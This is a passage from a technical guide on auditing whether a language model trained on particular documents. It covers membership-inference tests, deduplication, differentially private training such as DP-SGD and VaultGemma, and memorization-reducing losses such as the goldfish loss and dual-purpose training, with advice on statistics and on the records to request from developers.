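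Deduplication may also leave more evidence than the single-copy row suggests, because near-copies can survive it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that slightly different versions of a passage contributed almost as much to its memorization as exact copies did. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the LaTeX-derived text of a paper and tested with its PDF-derived text, about 35% of the effect remained, though the estimate is rough (95% interval 10% to 53%). Exact-match deduplication could easily keep both versions.

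### A test that deduplication did not weaken

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite in *AttenMIA*, that deduplication barely affects membership tests. Their method uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives to each earlier token as it processes a text. They computed statistics on these weights throughout the model, then trained a small classifier on labelled examples to distinguish members from non-members. The method requires access to the model's internals.

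They ran this test and several ordinary ones on Pythia models of three sizes trained on the Pile, a public dataset, and on matching models trained on a deduplicated version of it. The test documents were code from GitHub and posts from the forum Hacker News. Deduplication changed no test's AUC by more than 0.03. The stronger version of the attention test stayed at about 0.99 on GitHub and 0.7 on Hacker News. Some detection rates at 1% false positives changed more, but in no consistent direction. For the weaker version on GitHub, the rate rose by 8 percentage points for the smallest model and fell by 17 for the largest.

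There is good reason to doubt that these tests mainly measured membership. The documents came from MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* Its members come from the Pile's training portion and its non-members from the test portion. Duan and colleagues showed that the choice of non-members can change the results substantially. On GitHub code, a plain loss score for the largest deduplicated Pythia model had an AUC of 0.678. When they made the non-members look less like the members, by keeping only those that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC for the same model rose to 0.878.

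*Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three settings of MIMIR, which allow different amounts of overlap. Zaree and colleagues do not state which they used, but their high baseline scores suggest, but do not prove, that they used filtered non-members that differed from the members in content. For the deduplicated model with 1.4 billion parameters, their perplexity score, which ranks documents in the same order as loss, had an AUC of 0.86 on GitHub and 0.59 on Hacker News. Duan and colleagues got 0.656 and 0.503 for the same model with unfiltered non-members.

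A trained classifier can exploit such differences without detecting membership. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on word counts, without access to any language model, and tried it on six datasets in which researchers had collected the members and non-members after the models were released. It often separated the two groups better than the published membership tests did. Meeus and colleagues also warn that MIMIR's filtering could have introduced such a difference, even though the benchmark began as a random split.

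If the attention test relied on differences between the member and non-member texts, deduplicating the model's training data would not have changed the test's AUC, even if it changed the evidence of membership. An auditor can check for this by running the same classifier on a model trained on neither group. If the classifier still separates the groups, it is detecting a difference in the texts.

Another possible explanation for the result is that few of the tested documents had any copies to remove. Zaree and colleagues do not report copy counts. Duan and colleagues, using unfiltered non-members, found that deduplication did make membership tests less successful, although most were close to guessing anyway. The *AttenMIA* result is therefore weak evidence that a deduplicated model keeps its membership traces.

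### What to ask the developer for

To estimate a test's power, the auditor needs to know how many times the model trained on each suspect document. A developer's statement that it "deduplicated the data" is too vague for this. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which documents a large multilingual training set, shows how much the amount of duplication found depends on the method. In its web data, a fingerprint method similar in purpose to MinHash identified about 0.7% of documents as near-duplicates. A suffix-array search then found that about 22% of the data by bytes was duplicated.

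The auditor should therefore ask for the deduplication logs and the thresholds for a match. The logs should show whether the program removed passages or whole documents, and whether it compared texts across the entire corpus or only within each source or training stage. A document can survive once in each stage if the developer deduplicated the stages separately. Banaei and colleagues found such repeats easy to detect. Detection reached an AUC of 0.957 for Wikipedia pages that the model had seen in earlier training and then saw once more, compared with 0.874 and 0.900 for two groups of new pages.

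A log may also show that a suspect document was in the raw data. This is consistent with the developer's claim if a safety filter later removed the document, so the auditor should ask for records of what remained after filtering.

The auditor needs copy counts from before and after deduplication to tell which row of the dose-response table applies. The auditor also needs these counts for the control documents, whose membership is known and which are used to check that the test works on this model. If the model was trained on each control eight times and each suspect document once, success on the controls would greatly overstate the test's power on the suspect documents.

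Sampling weights, which determine how often training draws on each source, can undo the effect of deduplication. A document reduced to a single copy will still appear about four times in training if the developer passes over its source four times. Duan and colleagues found that membership tests improved steadily as models made more passes through their data, and they warned that heavy upsampling could have the same effect. If repeated passes act like extra copies, four passes would raise the detection rate for a single paper from 6% to about 41%. If the developer will not provide weights or copy counts, the auditor should plan for one exposure per document.

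These records cannot show why a developer deduplicated its data. The ROOTS team called deduplication "a key tool for language model projects" because it improves performance and reduces memorization, and Lee and colleagues urged all developers to do it. Developers can also have innocent reasons for deduplicating some documents differently from others. The ROOTS team found that its fingerprint method had wrongly matched some long documents, so it stopped using the method to discard long documents and searched them for repeated passages instead. An auditor who finds that a developer deduplicated technical papers differently from web pages should ask why before treating the difference as suspicious.

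## Checking for differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the finished model. Unlike the other countermeasures, it sets a mathematical limit on how accurate any membership test can be, including tests that nobody has invented yet. When a developer says it trained a model this way, an auditor needs to find out whether it did and what it counted as one record.

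### The limit on any test

Researchers developed differential privacy for databases about people, whose owners want to publish overall results without revealing whether a particular person is in the data. In machine learning, the published result is the trained model. The standard definition, as given by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in only one record. A randomised procedure M, here the training run, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

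P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can raise the probability of any outcome. At an epsilon of 2, the record can multiply that probability by at most e², or about 7.4. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit.

The limit on membership tests follows directly. Let D contain the suspect record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models for which the auditor's test reports membership. Then P(M(D) ∈ S) is the true-positive rate and P(M(D′) ∈ S) is the false-positive rate, so

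true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With an epsilon of 2, a negligible delta and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can detect more than 7.4% of members. Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − false-positive rate), which matters only when epsilon is large. Kairouz and colleagues proved that the two limits together are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy.

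The ceiling holds for any tester, even one with the model's parameters, unlimited computing power and every other record in the training data. Further processing of the model can't raise the ceiling, provided that it doesn't use the record again.

Actual detection rates can be lower than this ceiling. In the OLMo 2 experiment, which used no privacy measure, a test with a nearly ideal reference model detected 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which is below the 7.4% allowed by an epsilon of 2. For documents that a model saw once, an epsilon of 2 therefore permits more detection than auditors can expect even without private training. The practical effect of private training depends on how far the added noise pushes detection below the ceiling.

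### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a modified version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. Each update has four steps.

1. The program draws a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. The gradient lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's loss on that record. Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of the whole batch.
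3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program scales it down to length C. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and uses the noisy sum to change the parameters.

Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, writes the update, in slightly different notation, as

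θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + ξ)

Here θ is the parameters, η is the step size, gᵢ is the gradient of record i, and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most C, so its presence shifts an update by at most 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The record has no effect on most updates because it is not in their batches.

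Each update still reveals a little, and training takes many thousands of them. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total from the noise multiplier, the chance that a record enters a batch and the number of updates. It gives the total as an epsilon that holds for a chosen delta.

A single pair of epsilon and delta often makes private training look weaker than it is. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, describe an image classifier with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the pair alone limits a membership test's true-positive rate to 99.95%, but an exact calculation for the same training run lowers that limit to 61%. They found that the exact limit is often nearly the same as the limit for telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations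 apart. The table uses their conversion from epsilon to μ, at a delta of 10⁻⁵ and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Epsilon | Ceiling from epsilon and delta alone | Ceiling from the bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 26% |

The shortcut is not always accurate. Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb requires a noise multiplier of at least 2, and the best-known privately trained language model used much less noise, so an auditor should ask for the exact curve. They also warn against comparing epsilons computed at different deltas. An epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ can be a stricter guarantee than an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

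### Copies, long documents and collections

*LLM-CEG* (2026), a paper on auditing models trained on patient records, describes DP-SGD as producing a model that has learned from many records "without memorizing any individual's data". This is reasonable if each patient has one record. But the guarantee covers one record at a time, and in a text corpus the same document may span several records or appear more than once.

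VaultGemma shows how much this matters. It is a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy, on the same 13 trillion tokens as its earlier model Gemma 2 27B. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. One record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's program split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some sources more heavily than others, so a document could enter the data up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. (It does cover repeated passes over the same sequence, of which Google's figures imply about four on average.)

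A guarantee for one record implies a weaker guarantee for a group of k records. By the standard rule, which Ganesh quotes, epsilon becomes kε and delta becomes k · e^(kε) · δ. If a sequence appears twice, VaultGemma's epsilon for it rises from 2 to 4, and the ceiling on the true positive rate at 1% false positives rises from 7.4% to 55%. With three copies, the ceiling is 99.8%. With seven, epsilon is 14 and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so the limit is useless.

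The rule applies to any differentially private procedure, so it may overstate epsilon for DP-SGD in particular. Ganesh devised an exact calculation for groups and tried it on a common image-training setup. The exact epsilon still grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to about 50. A more careful calculation is therefore unlikely to bring the epsilon for seven copies back near 2. It is still worth requesting, because the standard rule can greatly overstate epsilon for larger groups.

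Long documents raise the same problem even if the developer used them only once. A scientific paper of 10,000 tokens fills about ten of VaultGemma's sequences, so the epsilon for the whole paper is about 20. The 7.4% ceiling applies to a single sequence, so it does not limit an auditor who tests the whole paper.

Per-record privacy does not rule out dataset inference, because the formal guarantee is weaker still for a collection of documents. A thousand documents of one sequence each have a combined epsilon of 2,000, which places no real limit on a test of whether the developer used them. The bell-curve ceiling gives a rough idea of whether such a pooled test would work. At an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, membership can shift a document's score by at most 0.5 standard deviations. If a test achieved this shift for every document and the scores were independent, the difference between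 a member and a matched non-member would have a standardized effect, d, of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, and the test would need 50 pairs by the sample-size formula. A real test would need more, probably many more, because the ceiling describes the most exposed record possible and a tester who sees every update.

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on the emails of Enron employees, then tried to tell whose emails they had used, using only other emails by the same people. The attack's AUC was 0.881 without differentially private training, 0.679 with an epsilon of 32 per training example, and 0.647 with an epsilon of 2. An epsilon of 32 puts no meaningful formal limit on an attack's success, so private training can weaken a practical test considerably even when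 its guarantee is very loose. Both AUCs under private training were still above 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

Detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 4.4% to 8.8% under the strictest setting. This is probably noise, because the dataset has 136 people and the two percentages match three and six people out of 68.

### What VaultGemma can recite

Google also checked VaultGemma for memorization. It took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. None of the outputs matched, even when Google allowed 10% of the tokens to differ. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had reproduced some of its training text.

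*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) argues that this check was too easy to pass. Google had sampled its data evenly, so most of the passages had probably occurred only once, and models rarely reproduce such passages even after ordinary training. Diwan and colleagues instead used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, each with an opening that is always followed by the same text there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with a similar training recipe but twice the size, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

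These results are compatible with Google's guarantee, which covers single sequences but not repeated ones. They also do not prove membership, because models sometimes complete text they never trained on, and Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that it contained these passages. In one case, however, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, which looks like a random string, and correctly produced the second half. It could hardly have done so without training on some copy of the string. There is no similar evidence for most of the 7.6%.

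An auditor might therefore still extract a passage that is widely copied on the web from a model trained with differential privacy, but is much less likely to succeed with a protocol that exists in only one or two copies.

### What private training costs

The noise that hides a document also makes its content harder to learn. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model will respond much like one that never trained on that sequence, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to supply it. A privately trained model should therefore still learn general virology, which thousands of papers repeat, but mostly not details found in a single document. A developer that wants its model to know rare hazardous details would lose many of them by training privately.

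The loss is visible in VaultGemma's benchmark scores, here as percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says the model is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The largest gap in the table is on TriviaQA, which depends most on individual facts. Not all of that gap is due to privacy, because Gemma 3 is a newer design with a different training recipe.

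In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data mixture but is twice as large. They had models write encyclopaedia articles from a title, split each article into claims and used another model to check the claims against the matching Wikipedia page. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims passed this check, compared with 50.3% of Gemma 2 2B's. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although OpenAI released it in 2019 and the Wikipedia articles date from after 2020.

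In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each one appeared. At an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times. The training set held only about 30 facts, so the noise was large relative to the signal. VaultGemma, which was trained on trillions of tokens, evidently learned many facts at a stricter epsilon. How often a fact must appear to be learned depends heavily on the size of the dataset, so an auditor can't apply the figure of 900 to a large model.

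Private training also takes a lot of computing power. The noise in each update is the same size however many records the batch contains, so developers use very large batches to reduce its relative effect. VaultGemma's batches averaged about half a million sequences. Sinha and McKenna conclude that a developer with a fixed computing budget should train a much smaller model than it would without privacy.

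This may be why nobody seems to have released a language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy that is larger than VaultGemma, which Google called the largest open one in September 2025. In June 2026, Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* still presented VaultGemma as the proof that the method works at production scale, and Ramesh and colleagues used it as their only privately pretrained model. If the developer of a leading commercial model claimed to have pretrained it this way, an auditor should be sceptical. Strong performance on obscure facts would count against the claim.

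### Private fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining

A developer is more likely to apply DP-SGD only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Google warns in its VaultGemma report that this practice can create "a false sense of security", because private fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorized earlier. If the suspect documents were in the pretraining data, the fine-tuning epsilon does not limit how well a membership test can detect them.

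If the documents were in the fine-tuning data, the test's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the reference model. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B on several datasets with and without differential privacy. Their strongest test used a reference model fine-tuned in the same way on other documents from the same dataset. At an epsilon of 8, its average AUC was 0.78 for text resembling the pretraining data and 0.73 for other text, compared with 1.00 and 0.98 without privacy. For a simpler test that used only the original pretrained model as its reference, the AUCs with privacy were only 0.55 and 0.51. An outside auditor is more likely to have the second kind of reference model.

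Some of the strong test's success may not reflect membership. At an epsilon of 0.1, its average AUC was still 0.61 to 0.64. Exchanging a member for a non-member changes two records, which doubles epsilon to 0.2, so if members are chosen at random, the expected AUC should be no higher than e^0.2 / (1 + e^0.2), or about 0.55. The excess suggests another cause, such as a difference between the two groups of text, the influence of the reference model's own training documents or a fault in the private training. An auditor can make the same check. If the result is well above the limit, something is wrong with either the test or the guarantee, and the auditor should find out which before accusing anyone.

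Private fine-tuning can also weaken a model and slow its training. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports drops of several points on standard language benchmarks, even with methods that train only a small part of the model. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on people's preferences between answers. With an epsilon of 16, training took six times as long as it did without privacy. The model ranked the preferred answer higher in 55% of cases, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% for guessing.

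Private training also makes it harder for a model to learn new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of which described AI products that did not exist when its pretraining data was collected. When the model wrote about these topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. In this experiment, private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8 removed that benefit, leaving the share at 31.6%.

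### Records that would show private training

A developer that used DP-SGD should have records of it, because it could not have computed epsilon without them. The auditor should ask for:

- the definition of one record, how the program split and packed documents, and how many records contain text from each suspect document
- the training stages that used DP-SGD, and the data in each
- the clipping limit, and the code showing that the program clipped each record's gradient separately
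- the noise multiplier, and the code that added the noise
- the expected batch size, the size of the dataset, the number of updates and the method of drawing batches
- the accountant and its version, the value of delta, and the accountant's rule for when two datasets count as differing in one record.

Clipping by itself is weak evidence of differentially private training. Many ordinary training programs clip the combined gradient of a batch to keep training stable, which gives no privacy guarantee. When Kandpal and colleagues clipped gradients without adding noise, their test worked as well as before, whether they clipped the gradients of whole batches or of single examples.

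The method of drawing batches is easy to overlook. Developers often calculate epsilon as if each record entered each batch independently and at random, but ordinary training programs shuffle the data and work through it in order. Google began with a simpler way of loading data and switched to random draws for VaultGemma to get the best guarantee for the least noise. If a developer shuffled its data but calculated epsilon as if the draws were random, the real epsilon could be higher than the reported one.

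With these records, the auditor can recompute epsilon independently. Gomez and colleagues note that open-source privacy-accounting software does this in seconds on an ordinary computer, and the calculation does not require the training data. If the result matches the developer's, the figures are consistent, but the logs could still be fabricated. The auditor can compare the logs with evidence that is harder to fake, such as records of computing time and saved checkpoints, and with the model's performance on rare facts.

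If the guarantee holds and a suspect document fits within one record, a negative result is very little evidence that the document was absent from the training data, and a better test would not help much. The auditor should focus on a pooled test and estimate its power with control documents that went through the same private training and have similar lengths and the same number of copies as the suspect documents.

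## Checking for training losses that reduce memorization

A developer can also weaken a membership test by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For a language model, the loss is normally the average negative log-likelihood per token. The test measures a gap between members and non-members, which narrows when the loss gives less reward for fitting the training data closely.

### Ordinary regularization

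Most developers already use regularization methods to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a model keeps improving on its training data but not on new data. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out data stops falling.

Early stopping reduces memorization mainly in fine-tuning, where developers often train on a small dataset several times. In *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (Tran, Liu and Xiong, 2025), the gap between training loss and test loss grew steadily as language models were fine-tuned, so stopping sooner would have left a smaller trace of the training data. Early stopping can do much less in pretraining, where most documents are used only once or a few times. In the OLMo 2 experiment, one exposure left a measurable trace.

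Weight decay and dropout do not remove the trace either. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that neither prevents language models from memorizing text. Its experiments used weight decay, and a simple test still detected nearly all the documents that an ordinary model had seen 50 times. An auditor can therefore treat regularization as part of the baseline.

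### RelaxLoss

*RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) introduced an early loss designed specifically against membership tests. It was made for classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories. A classifier can reach almost zero loss on its training examples, or members, which makes them easy to recognise. *RelaxLoss* sets a target above zero. When the loss on a batch falls below the target, the training program stops lowering it and on some passes deliberately raises it. This keeps the members' average loss closer to that of non-members. It also spreads out the members' losses, which makes a single threshold less useful for separating the two groups.

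On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a membership test that thresholds the loss had an AUC of 0.84 after ordinary training. RelaxLoss reduced this to 0.67 or 0.57, depending on the target. But the test used the same threshold for every image, although some images are much harder to learn than others. Chen, Yu and Fritz left out a version with a threshold for each image because it required more computation and, they wrote, improved the results little or not at all, but later work showed that this was a serious omission.

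### The goldfish loss

Hans and colleagues designed the goldfish loss to stop language models from reciting copyrighted or private text. The model reads every token of a document, but the training program leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model is never trained to predict them there. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which tokens are left out. A passage that appears in several documents therefore has the same tokens left out each time, and the model can't learn them from another copy.

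Reciting a passage requires the model to get every token right, so a few tokens it hasn't memorized are enough to prevent it. Hans and colleagues give an example with 256 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.999, it recites the whole passage 77% of the time. If a third of the tokens have a probability of only 0.95, it does so about 1% of the time. A membership test instead averages over tokens, and in the same example the average log-likelihood per token falls only from −0.001 to −0.018, which is still far higher than for almost any unseen text.

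The goldfish loss prevents most recitation. After 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a model with 7 billion parameters recited 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. *Apertus* (2025), by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters pretrained with a variant of the method. The overlap between a model's continuation and the real text was 0.188 for book passages it had seen 128 times, against 0.178 for passages it had never seen. For comparison, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on much less text, using the ordinary loss. Given 50 tokens from each of 500 book passages it had seen 128 times, the model recited the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of them.

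The method has a known weakness with near-copies. If two versions of a text differ in line breaks, the hash can select different tokens in each, so the model learns from one version the tokens withheld from the other. This probably explains why Apertus still reproduced 22 of the 10,672 tested book passages largely verbatim. All 22 were from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible.

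### Why one membership test failed and another did not

Hans and colleagues also tested whether their method hides membership. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text mixed with 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. They tried to tell these passages from an equal number of held-out ones with two tests. One used only the loss, and the other, the zlib test, divided the loss by the passage's size after compression with the program zlib.

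With ordinary training, the loss test detected over 95% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It detected fewer than 10% when the goldfish loss dropped a quarter or a third of the tokens. The zlib test still detected well over 60% of members in every goldfish setting. These rates are approximate, because 0.1% of 2,000 non-members is only two passages. Hans and colleagues concluded that goldfish models "should not be trusted to resist membership inference attacks".

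They do not explain in detail why the two tests differed so much, but the likely reason is that a few very predictable non-members set the strict threshold. Four invented passages of equal length can illustrate this.

| Passage | Loss per token | Compressed size | Loss divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member article, ordinary training | 0.1 | 4 kB | 0.03 |
| Member article, goldfish loss | 0.8 | 4 kB | 0.20 |
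| Non-member article | 2.3 | 4 kB | 0.58 |
| Non-member list of place names | 0.6 | 1 kB | 0.60 |

The goldfish figure of 0.8 assumes that the model has nearly memorized three-quarters of the tokens (a loss of 0.3) and predicts the dropped quarter no better than it would in an unseen article (2.3). This is still far below the non-member article's loss. But the list is repetitive, so the model predicts it well without having seen it. To avoid flagging the list, the loss test needs a threshold below 0.6, which misses the goldfish member. Compression corrects for the list's repetitiveness, and a threshold of 0.4 in the last column separates members from non-members.

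A reference model usually makes a similar correction more accurately, because it can detect predictable text that a compression program can't. Tran and colleagues tested the goldfish loss this way. They fine-tuned three models on 3,000 samples each from Wikipedia or news articles, and compared each model's loss with that of a reference model. On news articles, the AUC with the goldfish loss was within 0.02 of the AUC with ordinary training. The Wikipedia results were similar.

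| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | Goldfish loss | Dual-purpose training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.513 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.463 |
| Pythia (1.4 billion) | 0.503 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.485 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.491 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.440 |

Both experiments trained models repeatedly on the tested documents, so the trace was strong to begin with. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the goldfish loss on documents seen once in pretraining. If the loss removes the trace from the dropped tokens and changes nothing else, dropping a quarter of all tokens would reduce the standardized effect, d, by a quarter. With the retrained reference from the OLMo 2 experiment, an auditor would then need 24 matched pairs instead of 14. Apertus drops only 2% of tokens, so the change should be negligible.

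### Dual-purpose training

Tran and colleagues developed DuoLearn, a dual-purpose training method that directly targets the membership signal. They first compared the model's loss on each token with a reference model's. The differences centred on zero for non-members, but for members they skewed towards lower loss across many tokens. Leaving some tokens out of the loss therefore can't remove the signal. DuoLearn trains the model on tokens it still predicts poorly while raising its loss on those it appears to have memorized.

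In tests, dual-purpose training worked about as well as differentially private fine-tuning. The detection rate at 1% false positives fell to about 2%, and the models kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning. On Wikipedia text, ordinary fine-tuning reduced Llama-2's perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) from 7.01 to 3.83, and dual-purpose training reduced it to 4.01.

A developer that trained this way could pass a standard test and keep much of the benefit of the documents. But the evidence for the method is thin. It comes from fine-tuning on small datasets, and Tran and colleagues suggest using the method in pretraining but have not tried it. All four of their main tests were standard ones. The strongest compares the model's loss with a reference model's, which is almost the same quantity that the training suppresses, so the method's success against it is unsurprising. Tran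 and colleagues also tried a stronger version, in which the tester supplies the model that the developer fine-tunes and then uses that original model as the reference. The AUC was 0.499, which is about chance, but this version measures the same quantity.

Dual-purpose training may also leave a different trace. With it, every AUC in the table is below 0.5 and lower than before fine-tuning, as are the AUCs for the three models trained on news articles. Training may have pushed the members' probabilities slightly too low. An auditor who looks only for unusually high scores would miss this, so the test should be two-sided. However, the reversed signal is weak. At an AUC of 0.44, a two-sided test would need about 345 pairs for 80% power, and more if part of the difference existed before fine-tuning, as Llama-2's starting AUC of 0.491 suggests.

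### How evaluations flatter a defence

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) argues that researchers routinely overrate defences of this kind, and identifies three mistakes they make.

The first problem is averaging over all records. On CIFAR-10 without any defence, a strong test detected 4% of members overall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. Measuring this took 20,000 trained models. The paper illustrates the problem with an absurd "defence" that publishes whether one person's record is in the data and reveals nothing else. In a large dataset, its average leakage is almost zero, though that person has no privacy.

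The second mistake is using tests that are weak or not adapted to how the defence works. The third is comparing the defence only with badly tuned differentially private training.

Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences with tests adapted to each. They also planted 500 images designed to be as exposed as the worst real cases, most often photographs with deliberately wrong labels. The table gives the detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate for some of the models.

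| Training method | Standard test, average image | Adapted test, most exposed images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.4% | 100% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA (learning from models that had not seen the image) | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DFKD (learning from synthetic images) | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% |

On the most exposed images, RelaxLoss leaked nearly eight times as much as DP-SGD, although the two had looked equally private in the standard evaluation. RelaxLoss was also less accurate. The DP-SGD model's resistance was purely empirical, because its epsilon was above 100 million, which is too high to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

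### Does the critique apply to language models?

Weak tests can make a training loss look more protective than it is. If Hans and colleagues had run only the loss test, the goldfish loss would have looked like a strong defence against membership inference. It was less effective against the zlib test, and it gave almost no protection against the later reference-model test. Dual-purpose training has not yet been tested with a method designed around it, and its reported AUCs may not hold under one.

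It is much less clear that a few of a language model's training texts are as exposed as the worst images in CIFAR-10. Mislabelled photographs are an extreme case because a classifier can reproduce the wrong label only by memorizing it, and ordinary prose contains little that is so arbitrary. Aerni and colleagues also trained their undefended classifier for 200 passes over the data, whereas pretraining usually makes only a few. In the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, verdicts on individual documents depended heavily on the training run. Some documents were easier to detect than others, but an auditor can't assume that any of them is detectable 99.9% of the time.

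Exposed texts, where they exist, help the auditor because one reliable detection would refute a claim that the training data contained none of the material. An average detection rate of 2% could mean that every document is nearly undetectable, or that a few are almost certain to be detected.

Finding such texts in advance is hard. Aerni and colleagues found that the most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical. The nearest equivalents in text are probably passages with arbitrary details, such as misprints or catalogue numbers, and documents with many copies. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proposes ranking training examples by estimated exposure without training extra models. But when it ranked snippets of film reviews by two estimates, the top-ten lists shared only one snippet.

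### Choosing statistics before seeing the scores

An auditor who relies on one statistic may pick one that fails. When Tran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia in the ordinary way, the reference-model test had an AUC of 0.967, while a well-known test that uses only selected tokens had 0.489. The best choice also varies with the type of text. Shi and colleagues compared 14 tests that need no reference model on an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. The best test on web pages had an AUC of 0.64 there but 0.49 on scientific papers. The best test on scientific papers had an AUC of 0.63 there but 0.52 on web pages.

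Running many tests and reporting only the best one makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor ran 14 independent tests at the 5% level on documents the model was not trained on, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The auditor should write down a short list of statistics before querying the model and correct for the number of tests. The main statistic should be the reference-corrected average where a good reference exists.

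The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four tests, each must be significant at the 1.25% level instead of 5%. With the retrained OLMo 2 reference, this raises the number of pairs needed for 80% power from 14 to 21, or to 25 if the tests are two-sided. With the published checkpoint, the number rises from 87 to about 157 for two-sided tests.

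Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when the statistics overlap, as membership scores do. A shuffling test avoids some of the loss:

1. Within each pair, the auditor randomly swaps the labels "suspect" and "non-member", or leaves them as they are.
2. The auditor recalculates every statistic on a common scale and records the largest.
3. After thousands of repetitions, the auditor checks whether the largest real result exceeds 95% of the recorded ones.

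Banaei and colleagues found that their average effect was 40 standard deviations from a randomized baseline. The split-sample procedure of Maini and colleagues is another option.

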